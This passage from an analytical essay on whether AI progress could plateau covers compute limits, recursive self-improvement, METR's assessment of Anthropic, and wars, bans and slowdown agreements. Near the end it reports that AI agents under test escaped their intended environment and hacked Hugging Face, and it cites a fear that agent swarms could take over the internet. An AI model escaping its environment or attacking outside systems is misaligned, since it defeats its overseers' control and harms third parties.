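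Those dates are already too late, since models reached a time horizon of a working week in November 2026. Horizons have been growing about twice as fast as the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from, and nothing suggests that compute growth has sped up to match. They estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year by working backwards from horizons, compute and their value of k. The same calculation with a doubling time of 3.6 months gives about 32-fold a year. Either algorithms have improved that fast, or something their model leaves out, such as the one-time shift of compute into reinforcement learning, produced much of the recent gain.

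Strict proportionality also overstates the slowdown if researchers' work contributes to algorithmic progress. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues let algorithmic progress depend on staff as well as compute, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% under strict proportionality. By the same formula, if compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.6-fold a year, horizons would grow at about 38% of the old pace, which is between the two cases in the table. AI systems that did the researchers' work would change the estimate further, but Whitfill and colleagues don't include that possibility.

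Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion for a different reason. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed one improvement at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a tenfold gain.

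The larger gains appeared only at scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating both curves to the training runs of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. The Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data, which also matters more in large models, added a factor of 3.7. Measured in orders of magnitude, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. A developer limited to very small training runs would have gained only about 20-fold over the same decade.

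If new algorithms help mostly at larger scale, a developer whose compute stopped growing would gain less from each one. It might also miss the best ones, which can look unimpressive in small tests. But the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters. The experiments also include no methods after 2023, so they predate reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, found little evidence that algorithms had changed how steeply performance rises with scale. But that analysis looked for a steady drift across many published models and could easily have missed the effect of a single switch from LSTMs to transformers.

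An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version of this dependence:

capability = min(algorithms, compute) × compute

With compute at 100 and algorithms at 100, capability is 10,000. Improving the algorithms to 400 doesn't raise capability until compute rises too. The appendix also gives a more hopeful reading of the laboratory results, which is that researchers may have invented methods that suit large scale because they knew compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they would have reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size. Nobody has tested how much they would find, because compute hasn't stopped growing since modern language models appeared. The doubling time is probably between those in the two lower rows of the table, from 6 to 12 months.

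### From a spending decision to a trained model

A new data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, including about two years of construction for the largest sites. Installing the chips takes weeks to a few months, and training takes weeks or months more, followed by testing. If a company breaks ground on a gigawatt site in December 2026, the site will open around the start of 2029, and the first frontier model trained there may come out later that year. The models of 2027 will run largely in data centres that companies started building in 2024 and 2025.

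A test of this delay has just begun. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect construction of data centres to slow after a November market crash that wiped out some $3 trillion and a backlash against them in the midterm elections. SemiAnalysis cut its forecasts for spending on AI chips the same month. *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the figures for 2028 and 2030, and *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, in the newsletter 456X Semi-AI (2026), gives the rest.

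| Year | New forecast | Change from the old forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | Almost none |
| 2027 | $627 billion | −19% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | −40% |

The cuts start in 2027, sooner than construction times alone would suggest, because chips are much quicker to order than buildings and a company can leave a finished hall half empty. Still, forecast spending rises every year, by an average of about 14% from 2027 to 2030. If chips kept improving by 49% a year, the new computing power sold each year would be about 1.7 times the previous year's, compared with 2.5 times now. 456X Semi-AI adds that most of the reduction reflects lower prices rather than fewer chips. If so, computing power would grow faster than this estimate. SemiAnalysis attributes the revision mainly to tighter financing and slower growth in AI companies' revenue,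 and less to construction delays.

### Can better hardware make up the difference?

Counting operations may understate how fast useful compute is growing. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown nearly twice as fast as raw compute, which grew 2.6-fold. This also affects training, because in reinforcement learning the model writes out every attempt, which is the same kind of work as answering a user. A developer could therefore do much more reinforcement learning without a matching increase in chips.

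This is good evidence against reading the chip figures too literally, but it covers a single year, and hardware improves in spurts. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. The next spurt may be late. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* cites a SemiAnalysis report that manufacturing problems have delayed Nvidia's next server system to 2028, and that the company has dropped its planned Rubin Ultra chip. Google and AMD could fill part of the gap. Serving customers may also use up much of the added computing power, leaving less for training, since Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for models' output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

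If compute growth fell from fivefold to 1.6-fold a year, algorithmic progress would have to rise from 3.5-fold to about 11-fold a year to make up the difference. MacCarthy and Klaus are optimistic for another reason. They think slower construction would let developers concentrate on useful applications. That could make AI more valuable to customers without making frontier models more capable.

### When the limits would bite

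The limit on the length of training runs will probably take effect first, around 2027, and could slow growth in training compute from fivefold a year to between three- and fourfold. Data centres already under construction should prevent a much sharper slowdown that year. From 2028, the largest planned sites fall behind the trend, the cuts to chip spending deepen, and OpenAI and Anthropic have less and less room to take chips from everyone else. By about 2030, growth could fall to between 1.5- and twofold a year. Developers could delay this slowdown by a year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips, leaving a smaller share for experiments or customers.

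Since these limits take effect over three or four years, they would slow growth rather than suddenly halt it. Epoch AI makes the same point about its own forecast and sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, because companies with a fixed amount of compute can still research and train new models. Compute would stop growing only if companies bought no more chips than they retired. Physical limits alone won't cause that this decade, but a war that cut off chip supplies or a severe enough loss of funding could.

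## Whether AI research done by AI can offset the limits

If compute growth fell to 1.6-fold a year, algorithmic progress would have to rise from 3.5-fold to about 11-fold a year to make up for it. Companies can't hire researchers fast enough for that, but AI systems might make progress that fast if they did much of the research. Better models would find better methods sooner, and those methods would produce still better models. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement.

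### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. With the compute used for experiments added as a separate input, it becomes

pace of progress = k × labour^a × compute^c / efficiency^b

The pace is the yearly percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency, and k is a constant. Labour is the amount of research work done by people or AI. The exponent a is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and b sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as efficiency rises. If a and c are both 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour or four times as much compute.

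Once AI does all the research, labour depends on how many AI researchers the available chips can run. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many. In the table, a is 0.5, compute is constant, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| b | Effect of each doubling on the pace | Months taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 19% faster | 12, 10, 8.5, 7, 6 | Accelerates |
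| 0.5 | None | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Stays steady |
| 1 | 29% slower | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | Fades |

Progress accelerates if a is larger than b and slows if a is smaller. The ratio a/b measures the strength of the loop. It is 2 in the first row, 1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. Even in the third row the doublings continue, so a weak loop slows progress without causing a plateau. Ord points out that this kind of model counts only the amount of AI labour. If the AI researchers also became more intelligent, the loop would be stronger.

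### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence on how far the loop has already gone. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks inside the company with a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public.

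METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a ratio nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

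When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The acceleration also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace.

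METR guessed that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without that help it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life".

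*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no clear obstacle to progress speeding up again in the coming twelve months. Of METR's findings, this one bears most directly on a plateau, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. Anthropic also redacted most of METR's best evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

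Anthropic's earlier public statement about its progress was on the cautious side, although a company about to sell shares might be expected to exaggerate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

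### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026), who had not seen the redacted evidence, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall rate of progress would take about ten times as much research work. The estimate assumes that compute and algorithms each contribute half of all progress. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must advance three times as fast to double the total, though Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. If algorithmic progress grows with roughly the square root of research labour, that speedup requires four to nine times as much research work. Cotra raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times.

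Published data on programming support a smaller effect. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the real gain. If coding had been half of the research work and nothing else got faster, researchers would be about 2.8 times as productive by the same kind of formula. Algorithms would then advance 1.7 times as fast and overall capability about 1.3 times as fast, which is the bottom of METR's range. Any further speedup has to come from help with other work, gains since the spring, or causes other than AI.

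The formula may also overstate what labour can contribute, because it assumes that more thinking can always replace experiments. Consider a project with six days of thinking and coding and four days of waiting for experiments to run. Researchers who worked ten times as fast would finish in 4.6 days instead of ten, and even infinitely fast researchers would need four.

Cotra's point about easy ideas also implies that if AI made researchers ten times as productive once and then stopped improving, progress would speed up and then slow towards its old pace as ideas became harder to find. AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at the doubled rate. METR has measured about a year of faster progress, which is too short a period to show whether it will last.

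### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

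About seven weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement. In an interview published on 29 November, he called it a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In that article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI that does the research alone.

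Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, and AI could then be a major factor in progress that isn't speeding up. Releasing models more often can also spread the same yearly improvement across more models. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a safety report backed by an index, and another reading of that index would be needed to show whether anything changed after October.

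The contrast with Anthropic may come from a real difference in how the two companies use AI, or from the measurements. Each company has its own index, and both indexes rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark. Neither result is much evidence about the rest of the industry.

### How strong is the loop?

In September, before METR published its assessment, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam, who also criticised the time-horizon charts, expects progress to remain very fast, but he argues that each step takes exponentially more resources, returns diminish sharply, and developers may need better AI merely to maintain the pace. He saw no sign of acceleration. METR's findings have since put that in doubt, though they rest partly on internal models he could not examine. The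 findings do not refute his main claim, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress.

On Naam's estimate, the loop's strength would be between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, each improvement leads to another a fifth its size, and so on. The total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25, so the loop adds 25% to the progress that would have happened without it. At 0.1, it adds about 11%.

Past growth rates give a rough second estimate. Suppose algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year while compute grew fivefold and research staff 1.6-fold, and the pace was steady because the growth in compute and staff just offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. With annual growth measured in orders of magnitude, and a and c both set to 0.5, b is (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.70) / 0.54, or about 0.83. The strength is then 0.5/0.83, or 0.6, and full automation would multiply the steady pace of algorithmic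 progress by 2.5.

The next table applies these strengths to a world in which compute grows only 1.6-fold a year. In the first row, the number of human researchers also grows 1.6-fold. In the other rows, AI has taken over the research and progress has settled at its new pace.

| Strength of the loop | Algorithmic progress per year | Total progress, as a share of today's pace | Time horizon doubles every |
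|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 1.8× | 36% | 10 months |
| 0.1 to 0.2 (Naam) | 1.9× to 2× | 38% to 41% | About 9 months |
| 0.6 (past growth rates) | 4.1× | 66% | 5.5 months |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating | No steady value | Ever less time |

A loop of strength 0.6 would make up for nearly half of the slowdown, and one as weak as Naam's would hardly help. A loop with a strength below 1 multiplies the progress that growing compute makes possible but can't replace that growth. If compute stopped growing, efficiency gains from even a loop of strength 0.6 would slow, with each doubling taking about 26% longer than the last. That is close to the OECD's "slows" scenario, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 30% longer.

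The estimate of 0.6 is sensitive to how fast algorithms have been improving. On the same assumptions, the loop's strength would exceed 1, and progress would accelerate, if algorithms had been improving more than about eightfold a year. Published estimates for recent years range from threefold to sixfold, but recent time horizons imply 32-fold. The shift of compute into reinforcement learning probably explains part of that higher figure, and AI's help with research may explain more, so human researchers shouldn't be credited with all of it. The evidence favours a loop that helps but can't sustain itself, though not strongly enough to dismiss acceleration.

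### What stops an accelerating loop

If the loop is strong enough to accelerate, capability in the standard equations reaches infinity on a definite date. Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If AI researchers needed two years to double the speed of computers, the faster computers would let them double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

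Nobody expects capability to become literally infinite, and Ord identifies one thing that would prevent it. Each step of the loop takes some time, which Ord calls the generation time, and capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If Solomonoff's researchers could never finish a generation in under three months, the first doubling would take 24 months, the next three would take 12, 6 and 3 months, and every doubling after that would take 3 months. Progress would stop accelerating, but it would still be extremely fast, at four doublings a year.

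A minimum generation time therefore ends the acceleration without causing a plateau. Growth could even remain faster than exponential if each generation brought a larger gain than the last. Capability would level off only if the gains per generation also shrank towards nothing, either because methods had approached a limit or because further progress needed resources that the AI researchers couldn't produce.

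Ways of improving AI differ greatly in how quickly they can be done. Developers can change the software around a model in hours, but a new pretraining run takes weeks or months, and new chips take years to reach data centres in large numbers, however quickly an AI designs them. Automated researchers would probably use up the quick improvements first and then depend more on the slow ones.

### Limits below, at and above human level

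*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, examines what happens after AI reaches human level. It estimates that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. Chips contribute about 1.5-fold, investment 2.5-fold and algorithms 3-fold. At that rate, effective compute would be a thousand times today's by the end of the decade.

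But they also think the current approach could reach its natural limits by then. They note that in finite systems, obstacles usually slow runaway growth long before it reaches infinity, which produces an S-curve. Nobody knows where growth would slow for automated research, since the automation has only just begun.

A limit below human level would most hinder AI's ability to speed up AI research. If models could run experiments but never learned which ones were worth running, people would still have to choose, and their judgement would limit the pace. METR found that AI can't yet lead the most important parts of training and that none of its test designs were useful. These findings show that the obstacle still exists, though it may not be permanent.

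Progress is less likely to stop at human level itself. Genewein and colleagues expect the compute cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year even if investment stops growing. At that rate, the same budget would pay for about a thousand times as many AI researchers after five years. They would duplicate much of each other's work, but if a is 0.5, they would still produce about 32 times as much research. However, the fourfold figure depends on algorithms improving at the old rate, and flat investment would probably slow that improvement.

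A shortage of data could still hold models near human level in some fields, because human writing contains few examples of work beyond human ability. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this fairly smoothly by training models on data from their own attempts at tasks, in simulations and in the real world. This is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and AI systems doing research could write huge numbers of tasks. In medicine or management, it may take months to find out whether a model's decision was right, and faster research doesn't shorten the wait. Automated research could therefore remove the data limit in some fields but only postpone it in others.

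AI research done by AI can only postpone the compute limit. Better algorithms get more from each chip, and AI may also design better chips, but even superhuman researchers would have to wait for factories and power stations to be built. Those delays would matter more as the easy gains in software ran out.

### A faster rise leaves less warning

A logistic curve goes from 20% below the matching exponential to 80% below it in the time the exponential takes to double four times. If time horizons double every seven months, as they did until 2024, that takes 28 months. At the recent rate of 3.6 months, it takes just over 14, and if AI research done by AI doubled the pace again, it would take about seven. Growth would still slow gradually. But METR's error bars would hide much of the bend, and developers might release only two or three major models in that time, so investors could reasonably see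 the slowdown as a sudden halt.

The loop would also make progress more sensitive to a shortage of chips. If a loop of strength 0.6 were running at full speed while compute grew fivefold a year, effective compute would grow about 660-fold a year. If compute growth then fell to 1.6-fold a year, effective compute growth would eventually fall to about 7-fold. Without the loop, the same slowdown would reduce it from about 17-fold to 3-fold. The automated lab would still improve faster than the lab without the loop, but it would fall much further short of plans based on its earlier pace.

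An outright loss of chips would slow progress more immediately. If a lab with human researchers lost half its compute, it would run half as many experiments, and its pace of algorithmic progress would fall by 29%, according to the equation. If AI did all the research, the lab would also lose half its researchers, and the pace would fall by 50%.

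## Events that could stop progress suddenly

Shortages of data and computing power would slow AI progress over several years, while wars, laws and agreements between companies could interrupt it much faster. To cause a sudden halt, an event would have to end growth in frontier capability within months and prevent further growth for at least a year.

| What stops | What can continue | Example from 2026 |
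|---|---|---|
| Training | Research on methods, and use of finished models | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| Public release | Training, and use inside the company | OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to approved organisations |
| Use of a finished model | Training of its successors | Anthropic withdrew two models for under three weeks |

Only a halt in training directly stops models from improving. If governments blocked releases for a year, a chart of public models would go flat while companies' unreleased models kept improving. At the recent pace, the first model released after the block would have ten times the time horizon of the last one released before it. Halting the use of a model mainly reduces revenue, although it can also slow research that relies on that model.

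### Losing the chips made in Taiwan

A war or blockade around Taiwan would be the worst shock to the chip supply. Taiwan had 92% of the most advanced chipmaking capacity, according to a widely quoted industry estimate from 2021, and South Korea had the rest. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia, Google and AMD, has since started production in Arizona, so Taiwan's share is probably lower now, but still very large. Most of the capacity for advanced packaging, which joins an AI chip's processor to its memory, is also in Taiwan.

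If shipments of new chips stopped, the chips already in data centres would keep working, and developers haven't yet used them fully for training. At 40% of its peak speed, the Colossus 2 site in Memphis alone could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times as many as the largest training run publicly known in July 2026. Developers could also move chips from serving customers to training. Frontier models would therefore probably keep improving for a year or more after the last shipment.

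In the worst case, training compute would stop growing immediately. The table uses the research equation that Ord adapted from Jones, with the same exponents as before. Algorithms initially improve 3.5-fold a year, research staff grow 1.6-fold a year, and compute for experiments stays constant.

| Time since compute stopped growing | Algorithmic progress per year | Total progress, as a share of the old pace | Time horizon doubles every |
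|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5× | 44% | 8 months |
| 1 year | 2.1× | 25% | 14 months |
| 2 years | 1.7× | 19% | 19 months |
| 3 years | 1.6× | 16% | 23 months |

After three years the horizon would be about five times as long as at the start, compared with a thousand times as long on the recent trend. Progress would slow drastically but not level off. If better algorithms help mainly at larger scale, and the laboratory comparison of transformers and LSTMs is limited evidence that they do, progress would be slower still and might stop.

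Intact factories could restart fairly soon after a blockade ended, but destroyed ones would take years to replace. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and reached volume production there in late 2024, in line with Epoch AI's lead time of four to five years. Samsung and Intel could convert some of their capacity sooner, though designers would have to rework each chip for a different manufacturing process. Meanwhile, if 5% of installed chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, 14% would have failed after three years.

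Export controls are a smaller threat to the frontier, because they mostly change which countries get the chips. Democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, according to Anthropic, which wants to preserve that lead. Tighter US controls on sales to China would hold back developers that are already behind. A dispute among the countries that supply chips, memory and chipmaking machines would be more serious. Hobbs and colleagues note that such fragmentation could restrict access to computing power, but could also push governments to invest heavily in their own. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls the narrow supply chain a significant source of leverage for governments that want to restrain AI.

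### Government orders and bans

In June 2026, a US government order took two frontier models out of use within hours. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day.

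Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The company said it had seen evidence of only a narrow one, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The argument is sound, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it. No developer can promise perfect safeguards, so a government that insisted on them could block releases indefinitely.

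The withdrawal had no visible effect on the frontier. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and training could continue because the order concerned only access to two finished models. In its November assessment, METR still found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up. The main harm to research was probably that foreign staff went without the best models for less than three weeks.

The release arrangements that followed also delay releases rather than stop them. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes how OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. OpenAI complied but said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) explains that a June executive order called for a voluntary framework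 giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

If the government used all 30 days and companies did nothing to start the review earlier, the best public horizon on any given date would be about 17% shorter than without the review, assuming the recent doubling time, but it would grow just as fast. Refusing to approve new models would have a different effect, but companies could still train them.

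The proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would restrict AI training itself. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. Either bill would have to pass both chambers and avoid or survive a presidential veto, so companies would have months of warning in which to finish training runs or move work abroad.

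A government order could take effect much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI and favours slowing it, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that the US government could require companies to slow down now, with little time needed to set up the rules. The simplest of its four options is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. Of the government measures discussed here, this pause comes closest to causing a sudden halt.

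If an order halted American development while the best foreign developer was six months behind and kept improving at its usual pace, the world's frontier would be flat for six months and then start rising again in another country. The foreign developer might take longer, since it would have less compute and fewer American advances to copy, but a year-long worldwide halt would still need either a large American lead or an agreement that included China. During the halt, researchers could look for better methods in small experiments, unless the order covered those too, and businesses could build better products on existing models.

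### If developers agreed to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a slowdown but rejects a stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that pacing does not mean halting training and that "progress will still seem fast". He proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators could verify the developer's promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability.

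The plan had plenty of support. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to set up a mutually agreed framework immediately. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's essay. But Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

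*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes a problem that support for a slowdown doesn't solve. Each company would be better off if all of them slowed down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

A binding agreement among AI companies to pause may be illegal under antitrust law, as *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. The lawsuit hasn't shown that talking about a slowdown is illegal, but it gives the companies' lawyers a good reason to advise against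 a private deal. A government order to pause would avoid most of this difficulty.

Anthropic has taken a much smaller step alone. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (getting the model to behave as intended). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of the competition, but for the frontier as a whole, a six-week delay at the recent doubling time would leave the horizon about 23% shorter than it would have been, and only if every leading developer waited.

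Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If a new model arrived every 90 days and made research 20% faster than the last one did, waiting 14 days would reduce the research Anthropic does in that time by about 3%. Waiting 60 days would reduce it by 11%, and 90 days by 17%. The 14-day wait is negligible as a possible cause of a plateau. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks it is also hopelessly inadequate for safety.

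In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

### An accident as the trigger

An accident can lead a company to pause training, as OpenAI did in 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their intended environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Separately, OpenAI found early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills, at which its own policy required it to pause development. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the company had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns.

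OpenAI's pause was narrower than some accounts suggest. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a two-week halt to the development and testing of advanced models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, but smaller runs continued.

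Progress resumed quickly. OpenAI described the pause on 18 August and released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later, with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The new safeguards will keep using extra compute, though, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. If training as a whole became 20% more expensive, the loss would equal about six weeks of growth in training compute. That loss would occur only once, and growth could then continue at its old rate.

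A much worse accident could overcome the obstacles to a longer halt. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's guess, but an attack close to that scale could persuade governments to stop training everywhere at the same time, even those that had refused to slow down for fear of their rivals. They might also demand proof of safety before letting training restart, and nobody yet knows how to provide it for the most capable models.

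### Capability held back, not exhausted

When an outside event stops AI progress, the technical causes of that progress remain. Suppose governments banned frontier training for a year while companies kept building data centres and researchers kept improving methods. If training compute then returned to its old trend, the first run after the ban could use about five times as much compute as the last one before it, and would also use a year's worth of better algorithms. The capabilities of the best models would stay flat for a year, then jump most of the way back to their earlier trend.

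If progress stopped because of technical saturation, lifting a restriction or adding chips would not make capabilities jump. Researchers could distinguish saturation from the effects of a ban even while the ban was in force, as long as small experiments remained legal. If small models still improved with more compute as the scaling laws predict, and new methods still helped, the ban would explain the lack of progress at the frontier. If those gains had also disappeared, models would probably have stalled without the ban.

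The rebound would be weaker if the stop had also prevented companies from adding computing power. After a war over Taiwan, developers would have no new chips waiting, so progress would speed up only as factories reopened. A long ban could have a similar effect by making data centres unprofitable, because lenders expect repayment on schedule whether progress stopped because of a technical limit or a ban.

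## How a stall could bring down AI investment

A company that builds a data centre with borrowed money owes fixed payments for years, but the revenue meant to cover them depends on customers buying more AI every year. This mismatch is the basis for Bengio's warning that a stall could cause a financial crash. For that to happen, customers would first have to stop paying more for new models. Prices would fall as rivals and free models caught up, and companies would cut their revenue forecasts. Lenders and shareholders would then withdraw, and builders would cancel data-centre orders.

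Parts of this chain appeared in the autumn of 2026, while frontier models were still improving quickly. That makes a crash more plausible but also weakens the idea that a stall has to come first.

### Who pays for the data centres

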